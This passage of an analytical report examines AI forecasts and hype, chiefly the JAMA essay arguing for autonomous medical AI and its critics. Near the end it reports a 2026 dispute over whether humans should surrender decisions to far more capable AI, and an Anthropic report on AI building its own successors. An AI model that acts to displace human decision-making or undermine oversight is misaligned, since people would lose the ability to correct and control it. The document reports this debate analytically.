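| Professional forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley | August 2021 | The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | OpenAI's models answered this correctly by early 2023 |
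| Superforecasters in a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | A 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | November 2024 | The hardest FrontierMath problems would "resist AIs for several years at least" | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a still harder set in September 2026 |

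LeCun's forecast failed most completely because it said "never". He argued that a model trained on text could not learn something so obvious because no text explains it. The argument overlooked how much a model can infer from millions of passages that mention tables, cups and pushing without explaining them. Anybody could test his prediction by asking a model, and a correct answer contradicts it, although LeCun could reply that such an answer does not prove that the model understands objects. He also had a professional interest in the claim, since he was promoting a different way of building AI.

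The other forecasters had less reason to favour a low number. Steinhardt's were paid for accuracy, and superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. Their 2.3% was a probability, so one surprise does not prove it wrong, since events given that probability should happen about once in 43 cases. AI specialists in the same tournament gave 8.6%, which was closer but still low. Tao was not hostile to the technology either, and has since worked with models on mathematics. He saw a sample of the problems and estimated from experience how long models would take to solve them, which turned out to be less than two years.

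### Do the errors lean one way?

In these cases, claims about ability were usually right about the direction of progress but wrong about the timing. Amodei, Hinton and Meta were too early, and Tao and the forecasters were too late. The exaggerated claims about GPT-4's bar exam rank and GPT-5's Erdős solutions fit this pattern, because a later OpenAI model did disprove a famous Erdős conjecture. A buyer who dismissed every exaggerated claim about ability would soon have underestimated what models could do.

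Claims about reliability did worse than claims about ability. "Hallucination-free" was true only in a narrow sense. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, but the actual figure was about 53%. Pieces and DoNotPay made promises without evidence that satisfied regulators. Better models have made errors rarer, but they have not made these claims true in the way they did for claims about ability.

Part of the difference comes from how the claims are tested. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but one false citation breaks a promise that there will be none. If a model is right 99% of the time, a company can correctly say that it does the task, but not that it never makes mistakes. A vendor could have kept a more modest promise, such as "about one answer in ten contains an error, so check each one", which is roughly what Thomson Reuters said of its own tests.

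None of the predictions that a whole profession would shrink has come true. A job requires reliability as well as ability, and employers, clients and regulators also have to accept the change. But Suleyman's deadline has not passed, Khosla set none, and hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has already weakened. Three or four failures are too few to show that the next prediction will fail, particularly when the earlier ones were about much weaker technology.

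Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose that half of 100 predictions come true, and that people remember one in five of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes. They will remember ten failures and one success, which looks like a failure rate of 91% instead of 50%. Regulators' cases are biased in a similar way, because regulators pursue companies they suspect and not those whose figures were right. The sceptical forecasts in the table were included because they failed, so the table omits sceptics who were right, such as those who told medical students in 2016 to ignore Hinton.

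The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a fairer sample because its questions were fixed before anyone knew the answers. On its four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so the tendency to underestimate AI's ability does not come only from selecting embarrassing quotations. All four questions were about test scores, so they cannot show whether promises about reliability or jobs fail more often.

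## How developers and investors have shaped the debate

Hospitals, employers and governments have to plan for AI before anyone can tell whether the latest predictions are right, so they rely on what other people expect. Many of the people with the most confident expectations build the models or invest in them. Sociologists have studied how such expectations affect a technology.

### How a promise becomes a reason to act

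Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argue that a promise about a technology attracts money, staff and allies. Those who took the money then have to deliver, so the promise becomes a goal with deadlines. Once enough organisations are working towards the goal, others assume the technology is coming and give this as a reason for their own decisions.

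Moore's law is a familiar example. It began in 1965 as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. Chip companies later planned their products around a version of it, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up the pace, and this planning helped it stay true for decades.

A shared expectation can therefore turn out to be right even if people adopted it for poor reasons. The theory is also hard to test, because its supporters can explain a success as self-fulfilling and a failure as hype. Here it is mainly useful for asking whether people checked a promise about AI before acting on it or only repeated it.

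### From a sales pitch to a decision

Software companies have usually charged per user. In *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024), Huang and Grady of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argued that companies could now "turn labor into software" and compete for the trillions of dollars that customers spend on services.

An example shows why investors like this idea. Suppose a customer has 1,000 employees who each earn $80,000 a year. A tool priced at $30 per employee per month brings in $360,000 a year. If the seller can persuade the customer that the tool does a tenth of the employees' work, which is worth $8 million in wages, it could charge half that amount and bring in $4 million, about 11 times as much. The seller therefore has a strong reason to describe the product as a replacement for workers rather than as help for them.

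Investors and trade publications make similar arguments about healthcare. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a "structural migration of value from labor-intensive services to software and analytics". In a research note for investors, *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System That Built* (2026), PitchBook expects the winners to include healthcare providers that build AI into their clinical work. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes an executive from a wearables company who spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors" at an industry conference. These sources don't show how many customers believe such claims.

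Developers also publish many of the tests that buyers use to judge their claims. OpenAI ran GDPval, and Microsoft tested its own diagnostic system. The results do not always favour the developer. OpenAI's first GDPval results ranked a competitor's model highest. But a company has little reason to pay for a test of work that no model does well, or to publish results that would put customers off. Nobody knows how many unflattering tests developers have kept private, so nobody can say how much this distorts the published record.

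Journalists can then broaden a claim. Fortune wrote in May 2026 that an AI system in Utah was prescribing medicine without a doctor involved. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, describes the programme more narrowly, as one that refills prescriptions. Refilling a prescription is much easier than choosing a drug for a new patient.

There is less evidence about how much the coverage affects decisions. Perrone reports that officials at Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, have talked with several medical chatbot companies, including the one behind the Utah programme. This shows official interest but not what caused it. Commonwealth Bank justified its withdrawn job cuts with its own figures on calls, not with an investor's forecast. Proving that a forecast led to a particular decision would usually require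 internal documents or testimony, which are rarely public.

### A paper that MIT disowned

A claim can also spread quickly without a company behind it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment in which more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed American company received an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The tool was not a language model, but people cited the paper as evidence about AI and research in general.

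Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and major newspapers and magazines covered it. In January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about it with the two economists, who took them to MIT. In May, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy, so the public record does not show exactly what was wrong.

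The paper reported precise numbers and used a design that resembled a randomised trial. It also gave both sides of the debate something to cite, because 82% of the scientists supposedly found their work less satisfying. But outsiders could not check the data because they did not know which company it came from. The economists and journalists who praised the paper had no obvious financial reason to do so, which suggests a result can spread simply because it fits what people already expect. MIT's decision removes one piece of evidence that AI helps scientists, but does not show that AI fails to help them.

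### The argument for AI without doctors

On 17 August 2026, the American medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel is a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. The essay makes an unusually direct case for replacing physicians with AI, in three steps.

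The argument starts from the claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks. The table lists some of the evidence, as summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Share of favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint, in 159 simulated consultations | 97% (Google's AMIE) | 50% |
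| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first, in complex written cases | 60% of 377 cases (o3) | 15.9% of 302 cases |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnoses within a budget, in 56 difficult published cases | About four times as many as the doctors, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's system) | |
| Choosing treatment | Appropriate treatment, in the simulated consultations | 90% (AMIE) | 37% |
| Managing long-term illness | Median time for patients with type 2 diabetes to reach their best insulin dose | 15 days (a voice assistant) | More than 56 days |

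Only the last row involved real patients, and there were just 32. Adjusting an insulin dose is also a small part of diabetes care.

The second step in the argument is that adding a doctor worsens the results once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. The essay cites Vaccaro's analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which is weaker than finding that they did worse. Emanuel and his co-authors offer two explanations: doctors may overrule advice even when told it is more accurate, and they may lose skills they no longer practise. They also point to chess, where teams of people and computers once had an advantage but had lost it by 2017.

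The third step is that AI will keep improving while doctors will not. The essay concludes that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

Emanuel explained the reasoning behind the second step to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who overrule such an AI would probably introduce more errors than they fix, because there are so few to catch. This reasoning is sound, but no result in the table comes close to 99.9% accuracy. At o3's 60% accuracy, there are far more errors to catch, though a doctor who correctly diagnoses 16% of such cases working alone may not catch many.

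The conclusion also depends on how the doctor and AI work together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first did nearly as well as the model alone. The essay's evidence is strongest against letting doctors overrule AI at will.

### Who gains if the argument is right

Vinod Khosla, who predicted in 2012 that the average doctor would eventually be unnecessary, was an early investor in OpenAI. He also invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son Neal runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare. Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses that doctors at his son's company supervise AI assistants. The company currently sells a human-AI team, but it could save on doctors'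 time if regulators stopped requiring supervision.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks critics make too much of this, because most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be an exaggeration. The Medical Republic cites an audit of the journal's 2016 editorials on drugs and devices, which found a relevant financial conflict in nearly 22% of those with an American physician as an author. Prasad is right that a conflict of interest does not make an argument false, but it is a reason to look closely at which studies the essay includes and leaves out.

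For example, epocrates reports that the essay dismisses a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay relies on another old result, GPT-4's 92% in Goh's diagnosis trial. This is partly defensible, because a newer model may beat doctors even if an older one lost to them, and probably will if the older one won. The same reasoning does not work for human-AI teams, because doctors can also get better at using AI. The essay also lists other evidence against its conclusion, including studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, and says that AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

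Not all investors agreed with the essay either. Fitt Insider, a health industry newsletter, reports that the investment firm a16z questioned whether current benchmarks show that AI works in real medicine. The newsletter misquotes the essay's conclusion as "unsettling but seems profitable", with "profitable" in place of the original "probable".

### Objections from doctors

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*). But a simulation can be blinded, as Goh's trial was. Whyte's objection that simulated patients cannot show how AI would do with real ones is stronger. He also wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". This is a fair objection to replacing doctors entirely, but the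 essay limits its claim to five tasks and says that surgery and other physical procedures still need people.

Sumant Ranji, a doctor who writes about healthcare quality, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that doing better on a measurable step of care does not necessarily make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved clinicians' notes without a clear effect on treatment failures. This is a serious problem for Emanuel's essay, whose evidence mostly concerns single steps such as naming a diagnosis. However, the trial did not test AI alone, and the clinicians often ignored advice that experts considered sound, so Emanuel could cite the same trial as evidence that human involvement makes AI less effective.

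Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, whose book the *JAMA* essay criticises, accepts more of the argument than Whyte does. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may sometimes make its decisions worse. He also expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts in a disorganised case. His main objection is that doctors do other things that patients value. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whom a manager might replace with an automatic door before noticing that the doorman did more than open doors.

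Wachter also pointed to the study by Bean and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did much worse than the model did when given the full case. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who argue that Bean's participants were intermediaries describing somebody else's illness, not patients. Someone who had the worst headache of their life would say so, whereas a participant who had only read about it might type "bad headache".

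This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to their own evidence. They cite AMIE's consultations to show that AI draws out information better than doctors, but the patients in those consultations were actors, who also had to describe somebody else's illness. Real patients know how they feel, but they may not know which symptoms matter. Bean's study therefore leaves open how well real patients would do, but that does not justify calling it "just a bad study", as the reply does.

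A study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits gives the reply better support. An AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and suggested treatment. The doctors then saw the patients and could read the suggestions, but reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors' own. K Health, which supplied the AI, funded the study. The reviewers judged the recommendations, not whether patients recovered, so Ranji's objection still applies. The result also calls for the same caution as the one from the Nigerian clinics, where reviewers who read only the notes were more impressed by AI's suggestions than were doctors who had examined the patients.

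Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to the comparison with a doorman by pointing out that doctors' mistakes, unlike doormen's, kill people. They cite an estimate that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million people a year, and compare keeping a doctor in charge to letting people drive when self-driving cars are safer. Researchers have compared self-driving cars' crashes with human drivers' on real roads, but nobody has an equivalent comparison of deaths under autonomous medical AI and under doctors. The analogy therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the AI is safer.

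The essay makes a good case for testing AI on narrow tasks without a doctor, but not yet for using it that way routinely. Emanuel agrees that there have been too few studies in real clinics, and blames the lack of rules about liability and payment. He told Southwick that people only begin to work out such rules once they "accept that we're going to have autonomous clinical AI". Borup and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a prediction becomes the reason to build what would make it possible. Emanuel's point is also practical, because a hospital cannot run a trial if nobody knows who would pay for an injury.

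Even if the tests succeed, someone has to be responsible for the results. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that doctors must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Rodman helped run several of the studies in which models outscored doctors, so he has no obvious reason to play down what the models can do, but his argument is about accountability and does not depend on their accuracy.

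### From a journal to the health secretary

*JAMA*'s press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study", and *Forbes* described it as new research, according to The Medical Republic. Both descriptions made an opinion essay sound like a new experiment. On the day the essay came out, the trade magazine Physicians Practice published *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), which covered the essay's forecast about some kinds of work and asked readers whether their practice was ready.

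Six weeks later, on 29 September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". Perrone reports that the summit's sponsors, who included OpenAI and Anthropic, paid up to $300,000, and that many of the sponsors received speaking slots.

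Kennedy also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him it would now be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. Felipe Millon, an OpenAI executive, made a similar claim at the summit, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). The investor Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, had already said in April that doctors who did not use AI as a second opinion were "bordering on committing malpractice", according to Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*.

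This is doubtful as a statement about current law. Malpractice depends on the accepted standard of care, and Littrell quotes Richard Anderson, head of a malpractice insurer, as saying that a doctor who departs from that standard on AI's advice and harms a patient has by definition broken it. Anderson expects AI to become the standard eventually, so the claim may be premature rather than simply wrong. Meanwhile, it encourages doctors to buy OpenAI's products.

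There is no good evidence that the *JAMA* essay caused Kennedy's remarks. Kennedy cited Altman and the length of medical records, and Emanuel criticised him. Emanuel told Perrone that AI draws on the medical literature, so patients who consult it get the expertise that Kennedy tells them to distrust. Wachter similarly said that AI would give patients more insight into their health but mostly support what doctors already recommend.

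In the same week, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care, according to Landi (2026). This estimate of AI's ability does not by itself mean that clinics could employ a fifth fewer doctors, because the visits AI can handle may be shorter than the rest. If AI handled 20 of every 100 visits, and those took five minutes each while the others took 20, it would save about 6% of the doctors' time (100 of 1,700 minutes). McKinsey also advises healthcare companies on using AI, so a large estimate helps it attract clients.

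On 30 September the AMA and five other physician groups responded that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". The groups named nobody in their joint statement. They said that doctors ask questions, consider each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they provide. This reasonably describes what a second opinion from AI may lack, but harm to doctors' standing is not evidence that a claim is false.

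### Professional bodies also have interests

The AMA describes itself as the physicians' "powerful ally", and doctors would lose income if AI replaced them. In 2026, members proposed a resolution calling for model laws that would bar AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care and would block independent licences for AI "providers" (quoted in AMA, 2026). Such a ban would apply however well AI performed, so it would protect doctors' jobs even where it did not protect patients.

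The AMA's October framework is more open to evidence. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that the framework would let an AI system take on a defined clinical function if the system had earned that authority "through evidence" and maintained its performance. The framework would not license AI to practise medicine.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, has proposed a rival model law. It would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a person supervising each case. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The bill includes a warning against protecting "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", but Nonalgorithmic notes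 that the bill's cap on some damages would serve those of AI companies. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

These proposals differ most on what counts as proof. A hospital could judge either by asking who measures the AI's performance, whether it is measured on patients like the hospital's own, and whom an injured patient can sue.

### When critics repeat the promise

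Critics can spread a company's claims too. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts what a technology is advertised to do and then warns of the consequences. Someone who says that AI will soon make all lawyers redundant, and that this will be a disaster, repeats the seller's claim about what the product can do. If the claim is false, the warning may lead students to avoid law, as Hinton's advice could have led hospitals to stop training radiologists.

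Some writers treat alarming reports from developers as advertising. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who called an Anthropic report on AI that builds its own successors "a classic of the form". A frightening report can attract investors and still be accurate, and in this case there is independent evidence, such as *TasteVal*, that models are taking over parts of AI research.

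### Normal technology, or a public that underestimates it?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take AI seriously but don't accept its sellers' timetable. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They now write a newsletter of the same name, which describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

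Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Methods can improve in months. Products take longer because developers have to make them reliable, and adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

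The opposing view is that most people underestimate AI because they have not seen what it can do now. In *Something Big Is Happening*, a widely read essay from February 2026, Shumer argued that people who judge AI by free or old versions have a badly outdated view of it. He runs an AI company, so he has an interest in persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, likewise have an interest in finding an audience for scepticism about AI.

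There is good evidence for parts of both views. Professional forecasters and AI specialists underestimated progress on benchmarks, and within months AI proofs settled problems that had been open for decades. Opinions based on the chatbots of 2023 are badly out of date. Yet the share of companies that see an effect on profit has stayed flat, and employment among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI has not fallen relative to others. People can underestimate what models can do while investors overestimate how soon employers will replace experts with them.

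The two views differ more on how long the delay will last. AI can do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas electric motors could not help owners redesign their factories. Claude translated Bun in 11 days, and the new version was soon in wide use. This suggests a shorter delay in software, where automated tests can check the result. It is weaker evidence about medicine or law, where an employer also has to settle who is responsible and may not discover a mistake for years.

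### The November 2026 dispute over control

By late 2026, AI leaders were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to systems much more capable than themselves. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would do so, and often should. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

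Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

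Some employees' beliefs are weak evidence of a company's policy, and Amodei's denial is the clearest statement of his own position. His rivals also benefit if customers and politicians see Anthropic as the company that would give up control, particularly since Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public a month earlier. But the question still matters even though his rivals have an interest in raising it, just as the Khoslas' investments don't settle whether doctors improve AI's decisions.

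Amodei's distinction is also harder to apply to expert work than to driving. Diagnosing one patient is a task. But if the same model diagnosed millions of patients and no doctor reviewed its answers, its usual answers to questions such as how much risk justifies an operation would in effect become medical policy. A health system could let AI make individual diagnoses and still have people set the policy, but only if those people kept enough expertise to notice when the policy was wrong.
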